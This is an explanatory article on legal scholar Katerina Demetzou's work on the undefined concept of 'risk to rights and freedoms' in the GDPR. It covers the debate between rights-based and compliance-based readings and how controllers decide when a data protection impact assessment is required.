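# Katerina Demetzou on the concept of risk in the GDPR and in EU regulation of AI

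## Who Demetzou is and the legal problem she took up

Katerina Demetzou is a legal scholar who works on European data protection law, and mainly on the phrase "risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Several duties in the GDPR depend on whether such a risk exists, and some of the heaviest depend on whether it is "high", but the law defines neither "risk" nor "high risk". Since 2018 Demetzou has tried to work out what these terms mean. She has also compared the GDPR's impact assessment with the checks that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires for high-risk AI systems.

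### Career and writings

Demetzou earned a law degree from the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens in 2012 and a master's in law and technology from Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2015, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's staff page *Katerina Demetzou*. Before her doctorate, she was a trainee at Greece's data protection regulator, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, and at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. In 2016 she began doctoral research at Radboud University in Nijmegen under Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher who writes on law and computing.

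Her subject seems to have shifted during her PhD. Radboud University's project page, *PhD research Katerina Demetzou*, gives the working title "Data protection impact assessment" and a planned end in 2024. Her staff page at the Forum describes research on "high risk" as the legal condition for such an assessment. The university's defence notice gives the final title as *Risk to a Right under the GDPR*, with the subtitle "The Risk of Violation of the Right to Data Protection", and no longer mentions the assessment in the title.

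During the doctorate she also did policy work for the Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit organisation that studies privacy law and data policy. She was its Senior Counsel for Global Privacy in June 2023 and later an affiliated researcher. By April 2025 she had left. Her main texts, with the question behind each, are these:

- 2019: Demetzou's *GDPR and the Concept of Risk* (2019), a chapter from the proceedings of a summer school in Vienna in August 2018. What role does risk play in the GDPR, how far does the concept reach, and do technologies such as AI affect its meaning?
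- November 2019: Demetzou's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2019), an article in *Computer Law & Security Review*. What is the "high risk" that obliges an organisation to carry out an impact assessment?
- 2020: a chapter on the scope of risk, in a volume from Hart Publishing. What does a "risk to rights and freedoms" include?
- 2020: a chapter on the lists in which national authorities name the processing that needs an impact assessment. What do the authorities treat as high risk?
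- 2022: the Future of Privacy Forum's *Introduction to the Conformity Assessment under the draft EU AI Act*. How does the check that the draft AI Act prescribed for high-risk AI systems compare with the GDPR's impact assessment?
- July 2023: Demetzou, Zanfir-Fortuna and Vale's *The thin red line* (2023), again in *Computer Law & Security Review*. How does data protection law protect people about whom machines make decisions?
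- November 2023 and April 2025: two editions of a practical guide, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Conformity Assessments under the Proposed EU AI Act* (2023) and Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou's *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (2025). How does a company carry out a conformity assessment, step by step?
- 2026: the doctoral thesis, *Risk to a Right under the GDPR*, whose defence Radboud set for 2 March 2026. What is a risk to a right, when the right is data protection itself?

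Unlike the others, the 2023 article concerns enforcement more than risk. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts a narrow class of decisions, those made "solely" by a machine that have serious effects on a person. Demetzou and her co-authors examined how European authorities had handled automated decisions in practice, and then the laws of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa. They concluded that even where Article 22 did not apply, European authorities had protected people by applying the GDPR's general principles, rights and obligations. The Forum reported that the article won the Council of Europe's 2023 Stefano Rodotà Award for the best academic article.

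### What the GDPR regulates

The GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs the processing of personal data. Personal data means any information relating to a person, called the data subject, who can be identified by name or by something like a location or an online identifier. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, from collecting and storing to consulting, combining and erasing it. The regulation does not apply to purely household activity or to the work of the authorities that prevent and prosecute crime. It does apply to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there.

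Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A hospital is the controller of its patient records. A company that only hosts those records for the hospital is a processor and has fewer duties.

Under the principles in Article 5, a controller must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and collect it for specified purposes. The controller may hold no more data than those purposes require, and for no longer, and must keep the data accurate and secure. It must also be able to demonstrate that it does all of this, a duty the GDPR calls accountability. Every processing operation needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as the data subject's consent, a contract, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that the data subject's own interests do not override. Article 9 prohibits processing data on health, ethnic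 origin, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters, subject to listed exceptions.

These rules are based on two rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 gives everyone the right to the protection of personal data concerning them, whether or not the data are private. Article 8 is more specific than most fundamental rights. It requires that data be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and on the basis of consent or another legitimate ground in law. It also gives people the right to access and correct their data, and requires an independent authority to supervise compliance.

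Article 1 of the GDPR says that the regulation protects people's fundamental rights and freedoms in general, and "in particular" their right to data protection. So when a later article mentions a risk to "rights and freedoms", the phrase could refer to the right to data protection in Article 8 of the Charter, privacy, non-discrimination or any other right that processing may affect.

### Where risk enters the law

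Under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, controllers had a general duty to notify authorities of their data processing. The EU legislature abolished this duty in the GDPR. In Recital 89, part of the preamble that explains the articles but is not binding by itself, it criticized such notification as indiscriminate and called for procedures that focus on processing likely to result in a high risk. Lawyers call this a risk-based approach because duties increase with the risk of the activity.

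The word then turns up all over the text. Efroni, Mischau and colleagues (2019), in *The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR*, collected the explicit and implicit references to it, and needed ten pages for extracts from nearly thirty recitals and some fifteen articles. The provisions that matter most for Demetzou's work are these:

| Article | Duty | Role of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Take measures to comply with the GDPR and be able to prove compliance | The measures take account of the risk's likelihood and severity |
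| 25 | Build the data protection principles into the design of the processing | As in Article 24, alongside cost and the state of the art |
| 32 | Keep the data secure | The level of security has to fit the risk |
| 33 | Report a data breach to the authority | The duty applies unless a risk is unlikely |
| 34 | Tell the people affected about the breach | The duty applies if a high risk is likely |
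| 35 | Carry out an impact assessment before processing | The duty applies if a high risk is likely |
| 36 | Consult the authority before processing | The duty applies if the assessment indicates a high risk that the controller cannot mitigate |

Articles 24, 25 and 32 of the GDPR impose duties on every controller, and the level of risk determines how much each controller must do. From Article 33 onwards, risk determines whether a duty applies at all. A controller can cope with a vague concept of risk under the first group of articles, because it can err on the side of doing more. Under the second group it must decide whether the duty applies, and wrongly deciding that Article 35 does not apply can bring a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

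Recitals 75 and 76 of the GDPR come closest to explaining risk. According to Recital 75, risks "of varying likelihood and severity" may result from processing that could lead to "physical, material or non-material damage". The recital's long list of examples mixes two kinds of thing. Some are bad outcomes, such as discrimination, identity theft, financial loss, damage to reputation, or any other significant economic or social disadvantage. Others are features of the processing that are not harmful in themselves, such as the use of health data, the profiling of someone's work performance, the presence of children among the data subjects, or large scale. The list also includes cases in which people lose their rights and freedoms or cannot exercise control over their data. It thus presents the loss of a right, like the loss of money or reputation, as something to avoid for its own sake.

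Under Recital 76, the controller has to determine the likelihood and severity of the risk from the "nature, scope, context and purposes" of the processing, and an "objective assessment" should establish whether there is a risk or a high risk. The best short guide to those four terms is the explainer to the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities act together. Nature means the operations and technologies in use. Scope covers the volume of data, the number of people, the geographical reach and the frequency. Context includes the relationship between the controller and the data subjects, and any vulnerable groups among them. Purposes are the specific reasons for the processing.

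Suppose a warehouse scores its workers using data from their hand scanners. The nature of the processing is continuous automated logging, its scope is every worker on every shift, its context is a workforce that cannot easily refuse, and its purpose is to decide whose contract to renew. All four factors point towards a serious risk. But Recital 76 contains no scale for rating that risk, and no rule for combining a small chance of grave harm with a large chance of slight harm.

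### The impact assessment and prior consultation

A data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, is the duty that has occupied Demetzou most. Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* requires one, before the processing starts, where a type of processing is likely to result in a high risk, "in particular using new technologies". It names three cases in which a DPIA is always due:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
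- large-scale processing of the special categories of data in Article 9, or of data on criminal convictions and offences;
- systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

The warehouse would probably fall under the first case. These cases are only examples, and other processing can also require a DPIA. Each national authority must also publish a list of the kinds of processing that require a DPIA, and may publish a list of those that do not.

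Article 35(7) prescribes the minimum content, in four steps:

1. The controller describes the planned processing and its purposes. In practice it follows the data from collection to deletion and records who has access to them.
2. It assesses whether the processing is necessary for those purposes and proportionate to them. If the warehouse could plan its shifts without scores for individual workers, the scheme is in trouble at this point.
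3. It assesses the risks to the rights and freedoms of the data subjects.
4. It sets out the measures that will address those risks and demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.

During the assessment, the controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the data subjects or their representatives. When the risk changes, the controller must check whether the processing still matches the assessment.

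The EDPB's explainer adds a distinction to the third step. Some risks exist "even if everything works exactly as designed" because they come from the purpose or the design itself, as with long retention periods and unique identifiers. Others come from accidents, attacks and other abnormal events. A controller that thinks only about hackers would miss most of what is wrong with the warehouse, where the scores cause harm when the system runs perfectly. Under the explainer, controllers also record the risk before and after additional protective measures.

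If the risk stays high, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the authority before processing begins. Read literally, though, Article 36(1) requires consultation whenever the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which would cover nearly every DPIA. Recitals 84 and 94 point to a narrower reading, in which the controller must consult only if it cannot reduce the risk by means that are reasonable in terms of technology and cost. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can extend that period by six weeks. It may also use its enforcement powers, including a ban on the processing.

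A controller consults the authority because of a high risk to people, but under Article 36(2) the authority gives its advice if it thinks that the processing "would infringe this Regulation", in particular because the controller has not identified or mitigated the risk well enough. Article 36 does not explain how risk relates to legality, and scholars disagree about whether the risk in a DPIA is ultimately a risk of non-compliance.

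### What the law leaves undefined

Article 4 of the GDPR defines 26 terms, including "enterprise", "filing system" and "genetic data", but not "risk". Böröcz, in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data* (2016), observed that the GDPR uses the term in numerous provisions without explaining what a risk to a right is or how to assess it. Eight years later, *What could possibly go wrong?* (2024) noted that there was still no specific definition. Engineers and insurers speak of the risk of events they can count, such as fires. Risk to a right is harder to assess because a right can be breached, restricted or made useless in practice, and it isn't obvious which of these a controller should look for or how it would grade their severity.

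The other gap is the lack of a general threshold for when a risk becomes high. The three cases in Article 35(3) and the national lists settle this only for the processing they name. For all other processing, the controller has to judge its own project. The task is also somewhat circular, since the controller must already know a good deal about the risk to decide whether it has to assess it. Regulators have not imposed a common method either. In *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the EDPB announced a voluntary DPIA template and left organisations free to use whatever methodology they prefer.

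The EU is revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The GDPR's 2016 wording therefore remains the law for now.

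The meaning of risk is the first of the two gaps to settle, because nobody can say how high a risk is without knowing what it is a risk of. For example, a shop might keep its customers' purchase records for ten years longer than it needs them, on a secure server that no one ever opens. Nobody loses money or reputation. If risk means the chance of that kind of damage, the shop's risk is close to zero. If it means the chance of violating someone's right to data protection, the violation has arguably already happened.

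## What is at risk: people's rights or compliance with the law

The answer for the shop's old purchase records depends on which of two readings of the GDPR one adopts. Under the rights reading, a controller asks what its processing could do to people and their rights, while under the compliance reading it asks how likely the processing is to breach the GDPR. Demetzou has defended the rights reading. Raphaël Gellert, another scholar of European data protection law, set out the case for the compliance reading in 2017.

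### Looking for the meaning of risk in the GDPR itself

In the abstract of her 2019 chapter, Demetzou proposes to interpret the concept of risk using information from the GDPR. She takes as evidence the role and scope that the legislature gave to risk, then turns to the technology that controllers use.

In the GDPR, the risk is to natural persons. *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025) calls these persons the "assets" to protect, in the vocabulary of risk analysis. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A company that borrows this definition for its own business will think of its own objectives, and so of fines, lost customers and bad press.

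Legal doctrine gives another reason to start from the text. Dariusz Kloza, Thibaut D'hulst and Malik Aouadi, in *What could possibly go wrong?*, note that the GDPR does not refer to national law for the meaning of risk. They infer from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice that risk must be an autonomous concept of EU law. Courts would then have to give it one meaning throughout the Union, in light of its context and the GDPR's purpose, so a French court could not simply adopt the French regulator's definition.

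Demetzou names AI, algorithms and the "internet of things", meaning everyday objects that collect and send data. According to the abstract, these technologies are complex, behave with some autonomy, and process and generate vast amounts of personal data, all of which influences how we should understand risk. Each characteristic could make it harder for a controller to judge likelihood and severity before the processing starts. The controller may be unable to trace how a complex system would produce a bad outcome, and so have little basis for estimating its likelihood. An assessment made before launch goes out of date if the system changes its behaviour in use. A system that generates data can also infer things nobody gave it, so a list of the data collected understates what is at stake. For example, a smart electricity meter collects only readings, but someone could use them to work out when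 a family sleeps or goes on holiday.

### Which rights count

Demetzou returned to the scope of risk in the chapter "Risk to the 'Rights and Freedoms'", published in *Data protection and privacy* (edited by Hallinan, Leenes and colleagues, 2020). The book grew out of a conference in Brussels in January 2019.

Kloza and colleagues, who cite the chapter in their own account of the concept, say the risk covers every fundamental right in the EU Charter, and rights in national law as long as they do not undermine EU law. Recital 4 of the GDPR names several: private and family life, data protection, freedom of thought and religion, freedom of expression, the freedom to conduct a business, and the right to a fair trial. The freedom to conduct a business usually belongs to the controller rather than the data subject, and the recital mentions it because data protection has to coexist with other rights.

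Court cases show that data processing can affect people in ways that go beyond privacy. Kloza and colleagues counted 181 judgments of the Court of Justice on data protection, of which 90 mention risk. In 2003 the Court found that requiring Austrian public bodies to disclose the names and salaries of well-paid staff could harm those employees' chances of getting another job. In 2021 it held that disclosing drivers' penalty points to the public in Latvia could stigmatize the drivers. In both cases the processing worked as intended, and the harm depended on how other people would react to accurate information.

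The scope of rights matters less if the controller only has to measure its chance of breaking the GDPR. Kloza and colleagues report the objection that this compliance reading conflicts with "both the wording and the role" of risk in the regulation. Their footnote credits both Demetzou's 2020 chapter and Gellert's *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018). The sentence that reports the objection also defines non-compliance risk in nearly the same words as Gellert's 2017 paper. But Gellert defended the compliance reading in that paper, so the objection is very probably Demetzou's.

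The regulation supports both parts of the objection. Its wording is "risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons", and Recital 75's examples include discrimination and financial loss, which people can suffer whether or not someone has broken the GDPR. Article 35(7) also lists the assessment of risks to people separately from the measures that demonstrate compliance.

Risk helps determine what the GDPR requires. Under Article 32, for example, a clinic's security for its patient files has to fit the risk. If "risk" meant the chance of breaching the GDPR, the clinic would have to know whether its security was adequate in order to find out what security would be adequate. A defender of the compliance reading could count only breaches of other rules, such as the requirement of a legal basis, but this would only partly avoid the circularity because secure processing is itself one of the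 principles in Article 5.

### Gellert's case for compliance risk

Gellert (2017), in *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk*, began from a real oddity in the text. His argument runs as follows:

1. Article 35(1) contains a contradiction. A high risk to people's rights and freedoms triggers the impact assessment, but what the controller then assesses is the impact "on the protection of personal data". Gellert credits the legal scholar Claudia Quelle with noticing this in 2015. The text suggests that following data protection principles and reducing risks to rights are separate tasks. If they are, it is unclear what role the rights play, or how the assessment differs from an ordinary compliance exercise.
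2. Data protection is a fundamental right, and critics feared that a risk-based approach would weaken it. The Article 29 Working Party, in which Europe's data protection authorities then met, answered that people's rights and the data protection principles apply whatever the risk, and that risk only affects how controllers go about complying. Gellert holds that the GDPR adopted this limited version.
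3. The risk in the GDPR is therefore a compliance risk: the chance that a processing operation will not comply with the GDPR, combined with the severity of that failure.
4. Other rights come in at the stage of risk management, when the controller decides what to do about the risk it has found. Failure to comply has consequences for people, and these consequences amount to violations of their rights. The controller must take them into account when it decides whether to go ahead.
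5. The compliance reading thus keeps the data protection principles intact in every case, and still makes room for all the other rights that processing can affect.

Gellert's "compliance risk" differs from the risk of fines, lawsuits and lost reputation, which many lawyers also call compliance risk, and it does not justify ignoring people. Kloza and colleagues assign the risk of fines, lawsuits and lost reputation to a separate process that the GDPR does not directly address.

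In practice, the risk of violating people's rights is easily confused with the risk that companies fail to comply with the law. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) starts by separating the two. Since effects on people are hard to measure, it then suggests studying how data protection authorities set their sanctions, because the authorities will have to estimate those effects anyway. But a fine also depends on factors such as intent, past infringements and cooperation with the authority, and its ceiling can rise with the company's turnover, so two companies that do the same damage to the same number of people could pay very different amounts.

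The fourth step of Gellert's argument is the weakest, because he does not show that every violation of a right follows from a breach of the GDPR. If some do not, a controller that measures only compliance could miss them. He also writes that dealing with potential violations helps to determine "in practice" what compliance means. This is sensible, but it conflicts with his order of steps, which leaves violations to the management stage. If the controller learns from potential violations what compliance requires, it has to look for them before it can measure compliance.

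Quelle (2017) criticised the second step in *The 'Risk Revolution' in EU Data Protection Law*, arguing that one cannot ask controllers to adjust their compliance measures to the risk and also maintain that their legal obligations stay the same. If a low-risk controller may do less to comply, the law in effect requires less of it. In a version of this work for the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Quelle warned that the approach also relies on controllers themselves to improve compliance.

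Later legislation has brought the two readings closer together. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (Severity of) Impacts on Fundamental Rights*, observe that under many laws, analysing effects on fundamental rights is now part of compliance. A controller that never considers those effects therefore breaks such laws by that omission alone. This helps Gellert's argument, since compliance and rights are hard to separate, but it doesn't follow that the controller has to measure the probability of breaking the law.

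### Can a right be "at risk" at all?

In an earlier paper, *A risk to a right?*, van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016) raised a more basic doubt about the proposal for the GDPR. They warned that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict, and that the new assessments might themselves put privacy and data protection at risk. They suggested learning from environmental governance and the courts, where people relate risks to rights differently.

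The worry is understandable because judges and risk assessors usually answer different kinds of question. A judge decides, yes or no, whether an interference with someone's right was justified, whereas a risk assessor estimates how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and can give the result as a number or a colour on a chart. A controller that rates risks to rights in this way may come to think that a small violation is acceptable, as a factory accepts a small rate of defects.

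In his 2016 article, Böröcz defined a risk to a right as an activity, connected with the exercise of that right, that might limit it. Article 52(1) of the Charter permits such a limitation only if the law provides for it, it respects the essence of the right, and it is necessary and proportionate. A limitation of the right to data protection can be lawful or unlawful, and the GDPR itself contains the rules for deciding which. He concluded that the severity of a risk to this right has only two grades, depending on whether the processing violates the law.

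Böröcz acknowledged a drawback of that conclusion. With two grades, "high risk" plays no part in the evaluation, and the assessment under Article 35 becomes a "compliance-check". He wanted more than that and proposed a separate, comprehensive fundamental rights impact assessment, which would begin by identifying the rights that the processing affects. For rights other than data protection, assessors would rely more on constitutional principles and case law than on the GDPR. His position is therefore close to Gellert's on data protection and closer to the rights reading on other rights.

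Likelihood is as problematic as severity. PANELFIT's *The notion of risk*, part of a set of EU-funded guidelines, says that the risk in data protection comes from the controller's own processing and has a likelihood of 100 per cent, unlike a cyberattack, which may never happen. Böröcz, by contrast, wrote that likelihood can never reach 100 per cent. Kloza and colleagues think it is a mistake to call a consequence a risk if it is certain to happen.

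Much of this disagreement disappears once one specifies which event the likelihood refers to. When a warehouse starts to log its workers' every movement, it certainly interferes with their rights, but it is uncertain whether a court would find this unlawful and who will lose a job over a bad score. A controller that writes a single percentage into its assessment has probably confused these events.

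*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that fundamental rights and quantification are compatible and even intertwined, in response to scholars who question whether anyone can quantify harm to those rights. On its interpretation, risk assessors combine the severity and probability of harm through a balancing exercise like the one in fundamental rights law, which brings their work closer to a judge's. The balancing exercise leaves open how to rate the harm, and two careful people may rate the loss of someone's privacy very differently.

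### Two invented cases

Suppose a supermarket chain runs a loyalty scheme. Its customers have given valid consent and know how the scheme works. The chain stores only their purchases and their usual branch, keeps the data secure and deletes it on time. Its software sends discounts to the customers who seem most likely to switch to a competitor. One district, where most residents belong to the same ethnic minority, has no competitor nearby, so almost nobody there gets a discount and these families pay more for the same food.

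On the rights reading, this is a risk of discrimination, and the chain has to assess it whether or not it has broken a GDPR rule. A defender of the compliance reading would reply that the scheme only appears to comply. Article 5 requires fair processing, and a chain that never checked who loses out may not have met that requirement. The harm would then follow from a breach, as Gellert says.

This is a good reply, but it depends on a broad notion of fairness. If "fair" means little more than honest and open, the scheme complies, and the compliance reading doesn't cover what happens to the families. If "fair" also covers unequal effects, the chain can discover its breach only by looking at what happens to people in the district. It then has to do the assessment that the rights reading requires before it can tell whether it complies.

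The rights reading also has difficulty here with some residents who have no loyalty card, and about whom the chain holds no data. They are natural persons, the term used in Article 35(1), but Article 35(7) requires the controller to assess the risks to data subjects, and they are not data subjects. It is also unclear whether the district is protected as a group. According to Kloza and colleagues, data protection law does not protect groups, but Böröcz thought that the GDPR protects them indirectly, through the individuals in them.

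In the other case, a hospital forgets to list one activity, managing staff parking permits, in the record of processing that Article 30 requires it to keep. The permit data are accurate and secure, the hospital deletes them when someone leaves, and the omission affects no one.

If compliance risk were only the chance of a breach, the hospital's risk would be as high as possible, since the breach has already happened. Gellert can avoid this absurd result because his definition includes severity, and a missing line about parking is a trivial failure. But the natural reason for calling it trivial is that nobody suffers from it, so the size of the risk again depends on the effects on people.

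Defenders of the rights reading can say that this is a breach without a risk. However, data protection is itself one of the rights at stake, and Article 8 of the Charter requires an independent authority to supervise compliance with it, which the authority does using these records. Someone could therefore argue that a missing record slightly weakens every employee's right. To answer this, defenders have to distinguish the GDPR duties that give the right its content from those that only help to enforce it. The shop that keeps purchase records for ten years too long is in a worse position than the hospital, because it holds people's data without a purpose that justifies it, and Article 8 itself requires a purpose.

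The lack of damage does not settle either case. The Court of Justice has held that an infringement of the GDPR entitles people to compensation only if they have suffered actual damage. But that rule concerns compensation awarded afterwards. Kloza and colleagues maintain that a risk to a right can exist without harm or damage.

Demetzou's doctoral thesis may bear on this point. Its subtitle, as given in Radboud University's notice, refers only to the right to data protection, whereas the title of the 2020 chapter referred to "rights and freedoms". This is not evidence that she has revised her position, because the thesis could treat a violation of the right to data protection as the risk the GDPR is about, or examine it as one risk among several.

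### From risks to "negative consequences"

Like Demetzou, Kloza and colleagues reject the compliance reading, and they say that confusing risk to rights with the risk of non-compliance is a frequent problem. But they argue that even risk to rights, though a wide concept, is too narrow for someone who has to work out what could go wrong in a real project, and they propose looking for "negative consequences" of any kind.

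They give two reasons. First, some consequences, such as damage to the integrity of an election, fall under other laws or under ethics, and an organisation may want to cover them alongside the assessments it must do under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Second, other consequences affect people or bodies the GDPR doesn't protect, including groups, people nobody can yet identify, and the controller itself. In the supermarket case, this would add the residents without a card and the district as a whole.

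To find these consequences, the authors suggest a database that grows as technology and society change. Each entry would have several tags, such as the type of data subject and, where relevant, the type of vulnerability, so an assessor could filter for the entries that fit a planned project. This would help because, according to the authors, assessors commonly describe risks too vaguely to assess or confuse an event with its consequences. For example, a data breach is an event, and one possible consequence is that a violent former partner learns a woman's new address, which is specific enough for an assessor to judge how bad it would be.

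A drawback of the wider list is that it puts the company's own fines alongside harm to the people whose data it holds, and a company under pressure will find the fines easier to count. The tags could keep the two apart, but only if assessors use them that way. The legal duty also remains narrower than the list. In *Et si ça tournait mal ?*, a French version of their argument, Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025) again ask whether the risk is a restriction of rights or whatever could go wrong, and favour a comprehensive understanding. But in the longer article they accept that risk to rights under the GDPR concerns only consequences for data subjects. They also hold that the law requires reasonable effort to find those consequences, not success, so a controller is not liable merely because its assessment missed something that then happened.

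## When a risk counts as high

A controller that knows which risks to look for still has to judge whether they are high, because the duty to carry out a DPIA depends on it. In the title of her 2019 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, Demetzou called the DPIA "a tool for accountability" and high risk an "unclarified concept".

### Why accountability depends on the threshold

Helminen (2021) recounts in *Analyzing the Obscurities of the Data Protection Impact Assessment* that, under the 1995 directive, member states determined which processing was likely to pose specific risks, and the authority examined it before it started. The GDPR gives most of this work to the controller, which must comply with the law and be able to prove it. A DPIA helps with both because the controller has to think about a project's effects while it can still change the project, and ends up with a document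 that the authority can ask to see. The Article 29 Working Party, in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), called it "a process for building and demonstrating compliance".

But the controller, which must answer for its processing, also decides whether a high risk is likely and therefore whether it must carry out a DPIA. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview first published in 2019, says that skipping the DPIA because of a wrong decision is itself a breach of the law. If nobody knows what "high" means, even careful controllers can't be sure that they have complied, and careless ones can choose whatever threshold suits them.

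After the guidance came out, privacy practitioners interviewed for *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) still found it hard to identify high-risk projects, although they mentioned official criteria and their own experience. One relied on intuition, saying "more hands on data, more risk".

Helminen's bachelor's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology cites Demetzou's article for several points about the threshold. "High" refers to both the severity and the likelihood of a risk, so a controller has to estimate both. The GDPR explains the term by denotation, giving examples of what it covers instead of defining it. The law's broad concepts also help keep it technology-neutral, so it can apply to systems nobody had thought of in 2016.

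Denotation works well for projects that resemble the examples. A controller can infer from them that scale matters, but not how large the scale must be, or whether a small project with very harmful effects also counts. Broad concepts have a similar drawback, because a phrase that can cover any future technology gives a controller little help in assessing a particular one. Helminen accepts the point about neutrality but worries more about this drawback, and argues that the undefined terms could lead controllers to apply Article 35 wrongly and leave people unprotected.

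It is better to weigh severity and likelihood together than to require both to be high. If both had to be high, a women's refuge with a well-protected list of its residents' names and location would face no high risk, because a leak is unlikely, even though it could get someone killed. The EDPB avoids this result by accepting, in the explainer to its 2026 template, that a risk may be unacceptable if its potential severity is very high, even when its likelihood is low.

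### Before and after protective measures

A controller has to judge twice whether a risk is high. It does this first during screening, to determine whether it needs a DPIA. It does this again at the end of the DPIA, after deciding on its protective measures, and must consult the authority if the remaining risk is high.

According to the Working Party, the features of the processing count at the screening stage "regardless of the measures which the controller envisages to adopt". A hospital with thousands of patient records still needs a DPIA even if it plans to encrypt them. Otherwise, nobody would examine whether encryption was enough, or whether it reduced the risks from the hospital's own use of the records.

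At the end of the DPIA, the controller does take its protective measures into account. In the Working Party's example of personal data stored on laptops, the controller can go ahead without consulting the supervisory authority if it judges that encryption, access controls, secure backups and its existing policies reduce the risk enough. A controller must consult the authority if people could still suffer significant or irreversible consequences that they may not overcome, such as a threat to their lives or the loss of a job. It must also do so if it seems obvious that the risk will occur, for instance because it has left a well-known security flaw unpatched.

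A project can therefore be high-risk at the screening and acceptable by the end, which is what a successful DPIA should achieve. But the template's terms can obscure this difference. The EDPB defines "inherent risk" as the risk that the controller assigns to the processing with its initial planned measures, and "residual risk" as the risk that remains after it adds more. Inherent risk already takes some safeguards into account, so a controller that used it for the screening would be counting them too early.

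### Nine criteria and a system that scores job applicants

The Working Party drew on the three examples in Article 35(3) and on the GDPR's recitals to formulate nine criteria for the screening. It said that in most cases a controller can assume that processing which meets two of the criteria requires a DPIA, and that sometimes one is enough.

One test case is a retail chain that receives 20,000 job applications a year. Its software reads each applicant's CV and answers to an online questionnaire, predicts how well the applicant would perform, and produces a score. Recruiters look only at the top-scoring tenth of applications.

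| Criterion | Does the scoring system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes, it predicts performance at work |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Very probably, because most applicants lose their chance before anyone reads their application |
| Systematic monitoring | Not on these facts, but it might if the software tracked applicants online |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Depends on whether CVs and answers reveal matters such as health or union membership |
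| Large scale | Probably, but there is no numerical threshold |
| Matching or combining datasets in ways people would not expect | Only if the chain adds other data, such as loyalty-card purchases |
| Vulnerable data subjects | Probably, because the chain has more power than the applicants |
| Innovative use of technology | Debatable |
| Preventing people from exercising a right or using a service or contract | Yes, it helps decide who can enter an employment contract |

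The system clearly meets the criteria on scoring and on access to a contract, so the chain should carry out a DPIA. The system probably also falls under the first example in Article 35(3), which covers systematic and extensive evaluation of people. Having recruiters read every application would not necessarily change this, because the example requires decisions to be "based" on the automated evaluation, and a recruiter who nearly always follows the score is basing decisions on it.

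The other answers are less certain. The Working Party counts employees as vulnerable, along with anyone in an unequal relationship with the controller. In the April 2017 version of the guidelines, it explained that employees would often find it very hard to oppose their employer's processing for human resources management. An applicant who badly needs a job is in much the same position, but a surgeon with offers from three hospitals is not. On the innovation criterion, software that ranks CVs is less novel now than it was in 2017. But the Working Party included this criterion because the consequences of a new technology may be unknown, which could still be true of a new model inside a familiar product.

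Scale is even harder to judge, because the Working Party gives no thresholds. It tells controllers to consider the number of people, as a figure or as a share of the relevant population, along with the volume and range of data, the duration and the geographical extent. In one of two Finnish decisions that Helminen analysed, from May 2020, Finland's Deputy Data Protection Ombudsman found that the taxi company Taksi Helsinki should have carried out a DPIA for its security cameras, though the company had judged that it didn't need one. More than 2,000 taxis had the cameras, and they made about four million trips a year. The deputy ombudsman concluded that the surveillance was systematic and on a large scale, captured sensitive or highly personal data such as phone calls, and affected vulnerable passengers. Hundreds of thousands of people are evidently enough for "large scale", but it's unclear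 from this decision whether 20,000 would be.

The same decision dealt with Taksi Helsinki's scoring software, which counted how often customers ordered a taxi to decide who was a VIP. The deputy ombudsman held that this did not fall under the first example in Article 35(3), because the number of orders was not a personal aspect of the customer, but that the company still needed a DPIA under the general test in Article 35(1). The retail chain has a weaker case for falling outside the first example, since the GDPR's recitals list a person's likely performance at work among the personal aspects.

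Counting criteria does not always give the right answer. In one of the Working Party's own examples, an individual doctor who keeps patients' records meets two criteria, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but probably needs no DPIA. Similarly, a family bakery that scores six applicants in a spreadsheet meets the criterion on scoring and arguably the one on access to a contract, yet it is hard to believe that the legislature had it in mind. The Working Party allows a controller to conclude that a high risk is not likely even if the criteria suggest otherwise, but the controller should document its reasons and record the views of its data protection officer. If it is unclear whether a DPIA is required, the Working Party recommends doing one. The guidelines describe the assessment as scalable, so the bakery's could be short.

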